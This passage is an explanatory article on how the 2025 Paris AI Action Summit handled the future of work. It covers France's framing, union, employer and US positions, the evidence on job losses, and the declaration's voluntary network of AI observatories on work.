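# The future of work at the 2025 Paris AI Action Summit: France's framing, the commitments and their results

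## The summit and its future-of-work track

France and India co-chaired the AI Action Summit, an international meeting on artificial intelligence, at the Grand Palais in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Heads of state and government attended, along with company executives, researchers and civil society representatives. More than 100 countries were represented, according to the closing declaration published by the French president's office, *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive pour la population* (2025). The future of work was one of the summit's five themes.

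The Paris summit was the third in a series. The British government held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and South Korea hosted the second in Seoul in May 2024. Both grew out of concern about safety, especially the serious harm that the most capable AI models might do and what their developers would promise to do to prevent it. After Bletchley, President Emmanuel Macron decided to hold a summit in France. His special envoy for the event, Anne Bouverot, appeared before the foreign affairs committee of the French parliament's lower house on 5 February 2025. According to the minutes (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 31*, 2025), she said the aim was to make the subject more concrete, with examples from health, industry, climate and education. She also plainly stated an economic aim, to put France and Europe on the world map of AI.

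The agenda accordingly widened to five themes, with safety kept under the heading of trust. The French Ministry of Higher Education and Research (2024) published the list in November 2024, and the Élysée's *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* names an envoy for each theme.

| Theme | Envoy | Main matter |
|---|---|---|
| Future of work | Sana de Courcelles | Jobs, skills, working conditions and relations between employers and staff |
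| Public interest AI | Martin Tisné | An incubator for shared data, open models and tools |
| Innovation and culture | Roxanne Varza | The spread of AI through companies; copyright and pay for creators |
| Trust in AI | Guillaume Poupard | Safety, cybersecurity and the manipulation of information |
| Global governance of AI | Henri Verdier | A common framework for many separate international initiatives |

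India sat on the steering committee, took part in the working groups for all five themes and co-chaired the governance group.

### The envoys and the preparation

Bouverot came to the job from the technology industry. According to the World Economic Forum's short biography, *Anne Bouverot*, she holds a doctorate in artificial intelligence and worked for the first 20 years of her career at the telecoms company Orange. She then ran GSMA, the world association of mobile operators, and Morpho, a digital security company. She chairs the board of the École normale supérieure, one of France's elite colleges, and advises technology companies. In 2024 she and the economist Philippe Aghion co-chaired the government's commission on AI, which produced the report *AI: our ambition for France*. The Tokyo Forum's 2026 speaker profile, *Anne Bouverot*, still lists her as the president's special envoy for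 artificial intelligence.

De Courcelles, who led the future-of-work track, has a background in public administration and health but not in labour relations. Coursera's undated profile, *Sana De Courcelles*, describes her as executive director of the School of Public Affairs at Sciences Po, the Paris political science university, and as an affiliated professor in state reform and health. She previously worked at the World Health Organization and as a public-sector consultant at Capgemini.

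A steering committee of governments, international institutions, academics, companies and civil society met five times to set the summit's general direction. Under it, five contact groups, one per theme and each led by its envoy, met from summer 2024 to work out what the summit would produce. The Élysée counted more than 700 people in the contact groups and some 40 countries and international institutions on the committee, while the French Ministry for Europe and Foreign Affairs, in *AI Action Summit* (2025), counted more than 800 people and some 30 countries and institutions. The organisers also ran a public consultation, five meetings with civil society and about 100 preparatory events around the world.

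By the Élysée's figures, the work group was the smallest of the five, though the comparison is rough because some figures count people and others count organisations. De Courcelles's track involved almost 40 representatives of governments, international union and employer bodies, universities and companies. The public interest group had more than 200 members and the governance group had 70 partners. Work did not stand out in the announcements just before the summit either. In her opening statement to the deputies on 5 February, Bouverot named two initiatives that France was about to launch, a foundation for public interest AI and a coalition for sustainable AI. She mentioned work under the second, alongside the environment.

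### The track's aims and its vocabulary

The Élysée said the track's aim was the socially responsible use of AI "through sustained social dialogue". The track was meant to connect bodies that measure AI's effects on work, obtain commitments from companies, provide practical tools, particularly against sex discrimination in hiring, and encourage training. The first goal led to the network of observatories and the second to the employers' pledge.

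*Social dialogue* covers information, consultation and negotiation between employers, workers' representatives and often governments, including collective bargaining. A hospital that wants software to draw up its nurses' rotas might tell elected staff representatives what the software will do (information), hear their objections before buying it (consultation), and sign an agreement with the unions on how much notice nurses get of a changed shift (negotiation). A hospital that only informs the representatives can still say it practises social dialogue, so the term alone does not show how much influence staff have.

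The *social partners* are the trade unions and employers' associations that conduct this dialogue, representing workers and employers collectively. For example, bank employees' unions and the banks' association act as social partners when they negotiate a right to retraining for every bank branch in the country.

*Algorithmic management* is the use of software to recruit, assign, monitor, evaluate or discipline workers. In a warehouse, software may assign each picker the next item to fetch, time the trip and flag the slowest pickers for a warning. The practice does not require advanced AI, and much of it began on platforms for delivery riders and drivers. The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour, has studied how the same rating and surveillance methods reach ordinary employers in logistics and healthcare, according to AI for Good's *International Labour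 Organization (ILO)*. The ILO is the only UN agency in which employers and workers have seats beside governments.

An *observatory* collects and publishes evidence on how AI affects work. It might survey a thousand call centres, find that half now use software to score every call, and report the effects on stress and staff turnover, but it could not make any of them stop using the software. The ILO opened an observatory on 25 September 2024, during preparations for the Paris summit. According to Digital Watch's *International Labour Organization*, the observatory's subjects include AI, algorithmic management, work through digital platforms and workers' personal data.

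### What the track could build on

France had been working on the subject internationally for some years. Canada and France had proposed the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an intergovernmental forum with expert groups that started in 2020. One of those groups studied the future of work, including how AI affects workers and working environments, and how to preserve or even improve job quality, inclusion, and health and safety when AI is introduced. Its members were mostly academics. GPAI's *Future of Work Working Group Report November 2021* (2021) lists 34 experts: 25 from science, seven from industry, one from government and one from a trade union.

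In the same month, the French labour ministry and Inria, the national institute for research in digital science, founded LaborIA, a research laboratory on AI at work. Élisabeth Borne, then labour minister, signed the agreement on 19 November 2021. The French Ministry of Labour's *Signature d'une convention entre Inria et le ministère du Travail* (2021) sets out a five-year programme, funded by the ministry and run by Matrice, an innovation institute. LaborIA was first to survey companies between November 2021 and April 2022 on how widely they had adopted AI and how it affected their staff. From September 2022 it was to run six-month workplace trials on topics such as recruitment, working conditions and changing skills, and draw recommendations from them for other companies.

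The ministry justified the project with an estimate from the OECD, a policy organisation of mostly high-income countries, that automation would profoundly transform 32% of jobs within twenty years. ActuIA, a French AI news site, also reported the OECD's estimate that a further 14% of jobs could disappear, which the ministry's release left out.

LaborIA was still operating at the time of the summit. *AI@Work Labs* (Kumar, 2026), a report for Inria, describes it as a public research body that Inria and the ministry steer together, with the social partners involved. It looks for what it calls "capacitating" AI, meaning systems that improve people's skills and working conditions. LaborIA had close ties to the Global Partnership. It shared the working group's aim of identifying good practice in the use of AI at work, and its scientific director, the sociologist Yann Ferguson, was also one of the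 partnership's experts.

The most detailed text available to de Courcelles's group was a five-month-old action plan on AI in the world of work, which the G7 labour ministers had adopted in Cagliari on 13 September 2024. The United States, then under President Biden, was one of the seven. The G7 Labour and Employment Ministers' *Towards an Inclusive Human-Centered Approach for New Challenges* (2024) presents the plan as a set of options for governments "to consider", so it is not binding, but some of the options are specific. Employers should tell workers and job applicants when they use AI systems, and explain those systems on request. They should remain responsible for employment decisions even when an AI system makes them. Governments should monitor AI's effect on the labour market, with help from the ILO and the OECD, and promote collective bargaining over how companies develop, introduce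 and supervise AI. The ministers had some evidence in favour of consultation, since OECD surveys had found better outcomes for workers in firms that consulted them about adopting AI.

The Paris track kept the G7 plan's options on monitoring and social dialogue. The G7 ministers had also proposed strengthening labour authorities so that they could enforce the law on AI at work "through effective sanctions", but the aims the Élysée published for the track include nothing similar. *Ensuring decent work in the age of artificial intelligence*, an article by ILO director-general Gilbert Houngbo for the 2026 G7 summit, still cites the plan.

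France's Economic, Social and Environmental Council, a consultative assembly that includes unions, employers and associations, published its own study less than four weeks before the summit. *Analyse de controverses* (Truffat, 2025) mapped the disputes over AI, work and employment.

### 10 February 2025

The summit's first day took the form of a forum at the Grand Palais, with talks and round tables on all the themes. Work had a place there: Mexico Business News' *ILO Advocates Human-Centered AI at Paris Summit* (2025) reports that Houngbo spoke about it at the summit. Macron closed the day with a speech, published as *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2025). But the long discussion of work took place across the Seine, where the labour ministry held a conference of its own from morning to early evening and streamed it on YouTube.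 (The ministry held a second edition on 11 February 2026, whose programme is the Ministères Sociaux's *L'IA & le monde du travail* (2026).)

According to the programme, the French Ministry of Labour's *L'IA & le monde du travail* (2025), the opening speakers were the head of AI at Schneider Electric, the electrical equipment maker, and the head of digital transformation at Saint-Hubert, a dairy firm. The first session, on productivity and skills, began with three examples under the heading "AI observatories": the German labour ministry's observatory for AI in work and society, a British government survey of workers in several countries, and LaborIA. The organisers used the term loosely, since only the first is called an observatory. Erik Brynjolfsson, a Stanford University economist and the only speaker on the programme from an American institution, followed with the president of the Paris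 chamber of commerce.

The second session dealt with working conditions, health and safety. Janine Berg spoke for the ILO's observatory and Mark Graham, a geographer who studies the internet, for the University of Oxford. The French institute for occupational safety described a small, practical use of AI, tuning warning sounds in noisy workplaces. Algorithmic management and recruitment came next. Stefano Scarpetta of the OECD presented a new survey of employers on algorithmic management, and the staffing company Adecco and France Travail, the public employment service, described how they use AI in hiring.

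The first trade unionist on the programme, at 14:30, was Eric Manzi of the International Trade Union Confederation. He was on a half-hour panel of six that also included the French labour minister, Astrid Panosyan-Bouvet, Houngbo for the ILO and Roberto Suárez Santos for the International Organisation of Employers. The Brazilian labour minister, Luiz Marinho, and Roxana Mînzatu, a vice-president of the European Commission, took part by video. Another half-hour went to statements in support of the employers' pledge.

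An 80-minute session on social dialogue followed. The European Trade Union Confederation spoke first, then Ceemet, which represents Europe's technology and industry employers. Five French union confederations (CFDT, CGT, FO, CFE-CGC and CFTC) had a speaker each, as did three employers' associations: Medef, the largest; the CPME, for small and medium-sized companies; and the U2P, for local businesses. Four more people were scheduled to present good practice, among them Schneider Electric's vice-president for labour relations. With 14 speakers, each had less than six minutes, even before allowing time for discussion. This was the only part of the day in which French unions and employers answered each other in public.

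The last session, on gender equality, was mainly an awards ceremony. Panosyan-Bouvet and Delphine O, secretary general of the Generation Equality Forum, gave the Banque de France and Orange awards for equality in AI under a scheme of the association Arborus. The next day, the heads of state and government met in plenary at the Grand Palais, where their main text was the Paris declaration.

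## How France, unions, employers and the United States described AI's effect on work

Most people who spoke about work in Paris expected AI to destroy some jobs and create others. They disagreed about how fast this would happen, how the losses would compare with the gains, and how much say workers should have in how employers use the technology.

### France: productivity and wellbeing, on two conditions

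De Courcelles made the government's case in the summit's press kit, writing that AI could be "an incredible ally if we join forces" and could reconcile productivity with wellbeing at work for the benefit of all workers. The Élysée said this would require social dialogue and early measurement of AI's effects, which were two of her track's aims.

The argument is reasonable, because the same tool can make a job better or worse. Software that drafts routine letters might give a benefits officer more time for difficult cases, or it might leave her with twice as many of them and no easy ones in between. Which happens depends on whoever sets her caseload, so it matters whether she has a say in the caseload and whether anyone measures the result.

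Both conditions go back to the French Artificial Intelligence Commission, which Bouverot and Aghion had co-chaired. *AI: Our Ambition for France* (2024), the commission's report, called for social dialogue to be "the cornerstone of AI deployment" and recommended more research on how AI changes the number and quality of jobs. The commission expected no mass unemployment and thought the national effect on employment would be "generally favorable". It wrote that AI "replaces tasks, not jobs" and estimated that AI could directly replace only 5% of jobs in a country like France, because the other 95% include tasks it cannot perform.

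In standard economics, a machine that takes over a task affects employment in two ways. The firm needs fewer people for that task (the displacement effect), but its costs also fall, so it can cut prices, sell more and hire (the productivity effect). An accountancy firm that can prepare a tax return in half the time might dismiss half its staff, or lower its fees and attract many more clients. The commission thought the productivity effect was stronger for most company employees.

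The commission's own evidence came from a yearly survey by INSEE, the French statistics office. It compared 321 companies that adopted AI between 2018 and 2020 with 897 that did not. Employment had followed a similar path in both groups before adoption, then grew more at the companies that adopted AI, mainly because they created new jobs. But at companies that adopted AI for marketing or administration, the number of mid-level administrative and sales staff fell.

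The commission pointed out the main weakness of this comparison. A company that adopts AI may grow by taking customers from competitors, which then cut staff, so growth at the adopters does not necessarily mean growth overall. The companies in the sample had also adopted AI before ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

The 5% figure matches a study in which ILO researchers scored the tasks in each occupation. They found that 5.1% of jobs had high potential for automation, while 13.4% had high potential for augmentation, meaning that AI would take over some tasks and free up time for the rest. The International Monetary Fund used a similar method and found that AI could affect 60% of jobs, about half of which had high potential for automation. The French Treasury, DG Trésor, compared these forecasts of gross job losses, which range from 5%, according to the ILO and the commission, to the IMF's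 30% in advanced economies. The commission reported the IMF's numbers, but its headline figure was the lowest in that range.

It was more cautious about AI's effect on particular groups. It cited a study of an online platform where freelancers lost work and income after ChatGPT's launch, and noted that AI was already replacing some translators and voice artists. It also warned that algorithmic management could bring excessive surveillance and a loss of autonomy. It raised the possibility of sharing the gains from AI through shorter working hours.

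Work was a small part of how France presented the summit. The press kit lists three aims: wider access to AI, a smaller environmental footprint and effective global governance. Workers appear in one sentence under the environmental aim, together with the creative professions. In his editorial, Macron names work as a field that AI will transform and a challenge to anticipate, but he leaves it out of his closing list of priorities. Bouverot's introduction does not mention jobs. When she opened the summit on 10 February, she said that AI fuels "immense hopes and, at times, exaggerated fear", according to Dawn's *Paris summit grapples with real-world impact of AI* (2025).

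Macron's remarks to the press around the opening were mostly about investment and regulation. He announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI and told regional newspapers that "we should not be afraid of innovation", as Allwork.Space's *Paris AI Summit Raises Concerns Over Job Losses, Workforce Impact* (2025) reported. He thought it dangerous to have no rules, but also risky for Europe to give itself too many. The Élysée also wanted companies to adopt AI faster, which is slightly at odds with de Courcelles's conditions because consultation and measurement take time.

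### The ILO and employers: more jobs, but which ones?

Houngbo shared the commission's optimism about the number of jobs. He told the summit that AI would destroy millions of jobs but create many more, and that he was "not too much worried" about massive losses. He based this on ILO data and on trends he called "quite positive".

He worried that the new jobs might pay less and offer much less protection, as had happened with much work in the gig economy. He also expected women to lose more jobs than men, because AI was mostly replacing people in clerical jobs, which women hold disproportionately. This could widen the gender pay gap. The ILO study that the commission used found that 3.5% of jobs held mainly by women had high potential for automation, compared with 1.6% of those held mainly by men. The ILO reported that he asked for more investment in training, including by the public sector,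 and for more social dialogue.

Total employment can therefore rise even when many people are harmed. If a town loses 300 secretarial jobs and gains 400 in parcel delivery, it has more jobs, but few of the secretaries are likely to be better off.

Employers mostly argued for faster adoption. On the opening day, more than 60 European companies, including Airbus, Volkswagen and the French AI developer Mistral, launched the EU AI Champions Initiative. They wanted industrial firms to use more AI and new companies to emerge, according to The Jordan Times' *Labour impact and trade windfall on agenda at Paris AI summit*. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, argued in the newspaper Le Monde that anyone who wanted "growth, jobs and progress" had to let innovators innovate.

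The best support for this position in the French debate is a study of industrial machinery that the commission cited. It found that French companies that automated more than their competitors lowered their prices, increased their sales and employed more people. If AI has the same effect, a company or country that is slow to adopt it will lose customers and then jobs. That is a serious reason to adopt AI, but it doesn't settle how employers should treat staff as they do so. Employers made promises about that in their pledge.

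### Unions: the case for bargaining, and for a veto

Christy Hoffman, general secretary of UNI Global Union, discussed that question on a summit panel that de Courcelles moderated. The other panelists were Houngbo, Guillaume Faury of Airbus and Denis Machuel of Adecco. UNI represents more than 20 million workers, many of them in services. In UNI Global Union's *UNI GS to AI Action Summit* (2025), Hoffman said that even by modest projections, AI would displace "many millions" of people within five years.

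Her view is consistent with that of Houngbo, who also expected millions of job losses but was discussing the balance between jobs lost and jobs created. She was concerned with the people who lose their jobs. She argued that workers had good reason to be afraid, because they did not trust employers to consult them, protect their jobs or train them. Unions had long negotiated over new technology, she said, and "a voice on the job" reduced both the fear and the risk. She wanted ground rules set through public policy and bargaining.

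UNI also raised the poor quality of the jobs that AI has already created in its data supply chain. Sonia Kgomo, a former Facebook content moderator, attended the summit for African Tech Workers Rising, a UNI-supported project that organises these workers. They want better pay, safer jobs and accountability from technology companies for conditions at their subcontractors.

The CGT, one of France's largest union confederations, said in its written contribution to the summit that AI could bring progress if the market, and the big technology companies in particular, did not control it. But it complained that the organisers had not formally asked French, European or international unions to help build the summit, especially the future-of-work track, except through an existing committee for social dialogue on European and international affairs. The Élysée did count "international social partners"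 among the track's participants. Both accounts can be true if union representatives attended meetings but had no formal role in designing the track.

The CGT also objected in advance to the kind of results that the track was preparing. International action on AI at work, it wrote, could not stop at observatories, company "commitments" and non-binding charters. It asked governments to start work on two binding texts:

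- an ILO convention on AI, covering everyone who helps to produce AI or is exposed to it at work;
- a European Union directive on AI.

Inside companies, it wanted employers to be required to negotiate over AI, including how to share the financial gains, and labour inspectors to be able to impose penalties. Union representatives would have the right to veto the employer's AI strategy and the settings of the tools, and to propose alternatives. At a hospital, for example, staff representatives could block the purchase of rota software rather than only object to it.

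A veto could protect existing jobs but delay tools that would help patients or lighten the work. The commission's argument about competitors would also fully apply to a company whose rivals faced no veto. The CGT answers that a right to be heard is weak when the employer can go ahead anyway.

Other unions used more moderate language but also wanted rules. Christelle Caillet of the CFDT, another large French confederation, took part in the study of AI and work by the Economic, Social and Environmental Council (CESE). In the council's summary (CESE, 2025), she said it was imperative to regulate the development and use of AI, and asked for regular checks to correct bias. The council listed nine subjects for employers and staff to discuss before introducing an AI system, including job content, the intensity of work and the sharing of productivity gains.

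Eric Manzi of the International Trade Union Confederation said the outcomes of AI were "not predetermined", a view close to de Courcelles's. He concluded that workers needed stronger national and international regulation as well as collective bargaining. In a statement after the summit, the confederation also demanded that algorithms not replace human oversight of decisions on hiring, pay and conditions. The European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, reported that its president, Oliver Röpke, likewise called for "strong legal safeguards" alongside social dialogue.

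### Two American views: Vance and Amodei

US Vice President JD Vance gave the most optimistic account of AI and work at the summit. In his speech on 11 February, the last of his four main points was a "pro-worker growth path". He said that AI "will never replace human beings" and that AI industry leaders who talked about replacing workers missed the point. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), he argued that the most immediate uses of AI, in law, medicine and manufacturing, almost all supplement people's work. He added that AI would depend on power stations, factories and people who work with their hands. He expected workers to become more productive and to receive higher wages and better benefits in return. He also said that a workforce trained to use AI would attract back some of the jobs that companies had moved abroad.

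Vance said that government, business and labour organisations had an obligation to work together, and he guaranteed American workers "a seat at the table" in major federal policy decisions. Hoffman was asking for workers to have a seat at the table in the workplace. Vance also treated regulation as the main danger, because too much of it could "kill a transformative industry". The United States did not sign the summit's declaration (Deseret News, 2025). Richards (2025), at the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, called the speech a "much-needed paradigm shift" away from safety.

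The weak point in Vance's account is the claim that higher productivity leads to higher pay. Productivity gains can go to wages, profits or lower prices, depending partly on bargaining power. For this reason, the French commission called AI's effect on wages a major unknown.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, was one of the industry leaders who talked about disruption. He thought the summit had badly underestimated the speed of change, and called it a "missed opportunity" in Anthropic's statement on the event. He expected AI systems to resemble "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" possibly by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly by 2030, and said this could bring the largest change to the global labour market in human history.

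Amodei agreed with the French that the first step was to measure AI's economic effects, and that week Anthropic released an index of the tasks people use its models for. But he thought governments would eventually have to make sure everyone shared in the gains. If he is right about the speed of change, the slow negotiation that de Courcelles hoped for may come too late for many workers. Anthropic has a commercial interest in describing its technology as very powerful, so his forecasts need support from other evidence.

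In June 2026, Amodei wrote that measures such as collecting data on AI's effects on labour "are not enough", though they had felt like all that was possible. He suggested payments to people who have to take lower-paid jobs (wage reinsurance), incentives for companies to keep staff and better unemployment insurance. For the longer term he mentioned higher taxes on capital gains or on AI companies, according to 6abc's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei calls for stronger regulation of AI*. A month earlier he had sounded more hopeful about jobs. Fortune (2026) suggested this was either because new evidence had changed his mind or because gloomy forecasts had become politically damaging for Anthropic.

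### What the surveys presented in Paris could show

Sarah Darrall of the British government presented some evidence for the optimists at the labour ministry's conference on 10 February. It came from a survey of workers in 13 countries by the polling company Deltapoll, carried out between 18 December 2024 and 6 January 2025. Deltapoll surveyed 1,000 employees in each of 12 countries, including France, Germany, India, Japan and the United States, and 500 in Kenya. A slide in the Ministère du Travail's *Conférence internationale* (2025), titled "Workers are optimistic about the impact of AI", shows that 72% thought it likely that AI would improve their experience at work, 24% thought it unlikely and 4% did not know.

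That title is too broad, because the result covers only the just over 8,500 people, out of a sample of 12,500, who already used AI at work or were likely to within a year. If none of the others expected an improvement, about 49% of the whole sample would have expected one. The true figure is probably higher, but people who neither use AI nor expect to may well be less keen on it.

Even a perfect sample of employees would be a poor guide to future job losses, since it leaves out people who have already lost their jobs and graduates who haven't been hired. The question was also about the experience of work, and a tool can improve someone's work while threatening their job. Software might make a translator's day easier, and a year later her agency might decide it needs half as many translators. Similarly, the French commission had noted that consultants and managers who used AI felt more positive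 about their work but were also more afraid of losing it.

Such a survey is much better at showing how people use AI now, what worries them and whether their employer has consulted them. The OECD's survey of employers, which Stefano Scarpetta presented at the same conference, had a similar limit. It covered algorithmic management, so it is much more useful for understanding how companies direct and monitor their staff than for estimating how many people they will need. Managers are also not the best people to describe how it feels to work under such software.

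### The evidence in 2026

*Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (Chopard, Cotet and colleagues, 2026), a research review for the French Treasury, found no clear effect of AI on total employment. Of five recent studies of total employment, three found no effect, one found a neutral to positive effect in Europe and one found a negative effect in Britain. The reviewers attributed the lack of a clear result to low adoption, with only about 20% of EU companies using AI in 2025, and to displacement and productivity effects that tend to offset each other in companies that do use it.

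Houngbo and the commission have so far been right not to expect massive job losses, but young people have fared worse. Erik Brynjolfsson, who had spoken at the ministry's conference, and two colleagues studied American workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Between November 2022 and July 2025, their employment fell by 16% relative to that of other workers. One plausible reason is that AI is good at tasks with explicit rules, which companies often give to beginners.

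France shows a similar pattern. Employment in IT and information services fell by 3.0% between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. The whole fall was among workers aged 15 to 29, while employment in the other age groups rose slightly. INSEE did not establish that AI was the cause. Young people are more likely to have fixed-term contracts and usually suffer first when the economy weakens, and a Danish study of 2023 and 2024 found no effect of AI on junior staff. It would be surprising if AI explained the whole decline, but the timing and the occupations are consistent with some effect.

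Company announcements are weaker evidence. Employers blamed AI for 4.5% to 6.2% of the redundancies they announced in the United States in 2025. Some were probably using it as an excuse, since 59% of American companies in one survey admitted to citing AI to explain hiring freezes.

Most of this research describes AI models that newer ones have overtaken. The economist Axelle Arquié and her co-authors estimate that generative AI currently puts 3.8% of the work done in France at risk of automation, and that the share could reach 16.3% within two to five years. Chopard and colleagues still consider "creative destruction", in which new jobs replace old ones, the more likely outcome, because earlier technologies created more jobs than they destroyed. Arquié is less willing to rely on that history. She told a hearing at the Assemblée nationale that politicians mostly discuss creative destruction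 while the media mostly discuss mass job destruction, and that deputies should consider several scenarios. She and her co-authors estimate that more than 40% of occupations would have over 30% of their tasks open to automation if AI agents that carry out a series of tasks on their own become widespread.

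## The declaration and the network of observatories

The job-loss forecasts available in Paris differed widely, and they covered what AI might be able to do but included little on how employers were using it. Governments responded mainly by agreeing in the declaration to find out more through the network of observatories.

### What governments agreed to

The Paris declaration has six numbered paragraphs and mentions work twice. The Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published the adopted text with a list of signatories. One of its six priorities is to encourage AI deployment that "positively shapes the future of work and labour markets" and offers an opportunity for sustainable growth. Almost any policy would fit this description. A government could claim to be following the declaration if it subsidised robots for a car factory or if it required the factory to consult its staff before buying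 them.

Work comes up again in the list of actions, where the signatories "recognize the need to enhance our shared knowledge" of AI's impact on the job market by creating a network of observatories. They want to anticipate what AI will mean for workplaces, training and education, and to use it to foster productivity, skills, better working conditions and social dialogue. De Courcelles and the unions had asked for social dialogue about AI, but here AI is supposed to foster that dialogue. This may just be loose drafting, but it is the declaration's only reference to social dialogue.

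The Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) recognises a need for the network on work but does not promise to create it. The other two actions in the same list are more definite. Founding members "have launched" a platform for public interest AI, and a footnote names nine of them, including Kenya, Germany and India. The declaration also names the International Energy Agency as a partner for the observatory on AI's energy use. It names no founders or host for the network on work and does not mention the ILO.

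The declaration also omits job losses, collective bargaining and algorithmic management. It provides no money for the observatories and sets no date for them to start work or report. The European Commission had told EU governments in November 2024 that the declaration would be non-binding, according to the Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025). The G7 labour ministers' plan was also non-binding, yet it covered collective bargaining.

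One likely reason for the difference is the number and variety of governments involved. China and the United Arab Emirates, which do not allow independent trade unions, signed in Paris. They would probably not have accepted a passage on the right to bargain collectively.

### What happened to the labour language

Most of the text was settled before the summit. *Leaked*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, includes a full draft dated 30 January 2025. Its two labour passages are the same as the adopted ones, including the mistakes. The draft refers to more knowledge "though the creation of network of Observatories", where the drafters presumably meant "through the creation of a network". The same mistakes are in the 7 February version, the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). Apparently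 nobody revisited the sentence on work, though the drafters were still changing other passages. The 7 February version has a new sentence on AI governance, and the adopted text goes back to the January wording.

Earlier drafts may have had stronger language. In *Expectations for Paris AI summit agreement further reduced, draft documents show*, Hersey (2025) reported for the news service MLex on 4 February that the organisers were scaling back their ambitions again, including on human rights and "job protections". If he was right, the cuts to the labour passages came before 30 January, since those passages did not change afterwards. EU governments discussed drafts on 14, 21 and 31 January, so the changes probably happened between 14 and 31 January.

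The employers' pledge appears to quote an earlier draft of the declaration. Its preamble, in the French Ministry of Labour's *Pledge for a Trustworthy AI in the World of Work* (2025), quotes the declaration "adopted on 11 February 2025" as promising to "promote social justice by ensuring equitable access to the benefits of AI" and to protect human rights, fundamental freedoms and the environment. The promise on social justice is not in the adopted text or the versions of 30 January and 7 February. The most likely source is therefore a draft from before 30 January, perhaps one that EU governments saw on 14 or 21 January, although neither appears to be public. The file name of the ministry's document includes the date 31 January 2025. Its drafters probably copied the passage from an older version and did not check it again.

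As a result, companies signed a pledge that cites a more ambitious declaration than the one governments adopted. The missing words would have mattered to the ILO, which runs a Global Coalition for Social Justice. But they concern access to AI's benefits and would not have protected anyone from dismissal. Hersey's report is the only sign that earlier drafts went further on job protection, and he did not quote the wording in the opening of his article.

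### Who signed and who refused

The Canadian list of signatories has 58 countries, plus the European Union and the African Union Commission. All 27 EU member states signed, as did China, India, Japan, Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria. The Élysée's list includes Estonia twice and leaves out Cambodia. It also has organisations, including the UN, UNESCO, the OECD, Inria, Sciences Po and the AI company Hugging Face. It includes no trade unions and none of the employers' associations that spoke at the labour ministry's conference. The ILO did not sign in its own name either, although UNESCO, another UN agency, did.

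The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the declaration. Herbie Bradley, a former employee of the UK AI Safety Institute, had more or less predicted this after reading the leaked draft, telling Transformer that signing would not be in the new American administration's interests and that Britain should then strongly consider declining too. Transformer expected the emphasis on diversity, inclusivity and sustainability to put off the Trump administration. Vance's attack on heavy regulation, in his speech on the day of the declaration, suggests that the administration also had little interest in common international rules. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security.

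None of these objections was about work. The United States and Britain had both adopted the more detailed G7 plan five months earlier, although the United States had since changed president. Their refusal to sign should not be read as a rejection of the observatories, especially in Britain's case.

### Is more knowledge enough?

Most of the criticism of the declaration concerned safety. Bradley thought the draft contained "effectively nothing except for platitudes" and lacked concrete plans for technical research and government testing. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, called it a wasted opportunity because it included no action on AI's risks. Transformer added that the drafters had proposed nothing beyond observatories even for harms AI was already causing, a criticism that applies directly to work.

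Nick Moës of The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, was less dismissive. He called the energy observatory an "important step forward" and the public interest platform "promising", while asking for stronger international efforts against systemic risks and harms to particular groups. Although he was not commenting on the network for work, his argument that measurement is useful but governments need to do more also applies to it.

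Unions took a similar view. TUAC, which represents trade unions at the OECD, reported from a round table that unions wanted research on AI from the workers' perspective, focused on tasks as well as whole jobs. They also wanted governments to require employers to consult workers about AI. Even the CGT, which had warned in advance against stopping at observatories, objected to them only as a substitute for rules.

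The ILO has made the best case for gathering evidence first. Houngbo wrote in *A moment of choice* (2026), his report to that year's International Labour Conference, that the evidence on employment, productivity and working conditions was "still partial and evolving". He concluded that this uncertainty called for careful analysis and continued learning about policy. In the presentation *Science, Technology and Innovation in the age of AI*, Fredrickson, the ILO's research director, likewise described the network as a way to base the governance of AI's employment effects on evidence.

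The case for collecting better data is convincing where governments don't know what the problem is. Suppose a labour ministry has money to retrain 10,000 people. Without good data, it might prepare for losses among secretaries when AI is replacing junior programmers first, and waste much of the money.

The case for research before action is less convincing where governments already know enough to act. They do not need an international survey to establish that a warehouse worker who loses her job because of a score nobody will explain should get an explanation, which the G7 plan had already suggested. More research could show how common the problem is and which rules work best, but governments should act on the problem while they study it.

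The declaration also does not require signatories to act on what the observatories find. If the observatories found that employers in 20 countries were dismissing people by algorithm, no signatory would have to change a law or even reply.

### How the network works

The Collaborative Network of AI Observatories on the Future of Work is a voluntary platform on which publicly funded observatories, companies and non-profit organisations exchange knowledge and monitor the effects of AI and algorithmic management. The ILO and the OECD run it, according to Kumar, whose report for Inria gives the fullest public description. Fredrickson also lists the French government as one of its leaders.

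It has three aims:

- to help national and regional observatories work together and take a coherent approach;
- to produce more evidence, with methods similar enough to allow comparisons;
- to reduce the digital divide, so that more people have access to the opportunities AI brings.

An international network can probably help most with the second aim. Suppose the German observatory counts every company where anyone uses a chatbot, while the Brazilian one counts only companies that have bought a specialised AI system. Germany could look far ahead even if companies in both countries used AI in the same way. A common definition would fix this, and no country can introduce one alone. But the network is voluntary, so its members can keep their old definitions if changing them would be expensive or break a long data series.

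The network seems to have no public list of members. The best guide to its membership is who has spoken for it, beginning with the German, British and French speakers at the labour ministry's conference on 10 February 2025. Sarah Darrall's slides on the British-led survey of workers are headed "Network of AI Observatories on Work" (French Ministry of Labour, 2025). On 11 February, the British government declined to sign the declaration that called for such a network.

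Britain stayed involved despite refusing to sign, and a year later a senior official from the same department was on the programme to present its findings. Countries can therefore take part without signing the declaration, which does not oblige its signatories to participate. The refusal seems to have made little practical difference to the observatories.

### The five labs

The network includes AI@Work Labs, itself an Inria-coordinated network of five research bodies that study AI in real workplaces.

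| Lab | Country | Main backers | Example of its work |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaborIA | France | Labour ministry and Inria | A field study of AI at each stage of recruitment |
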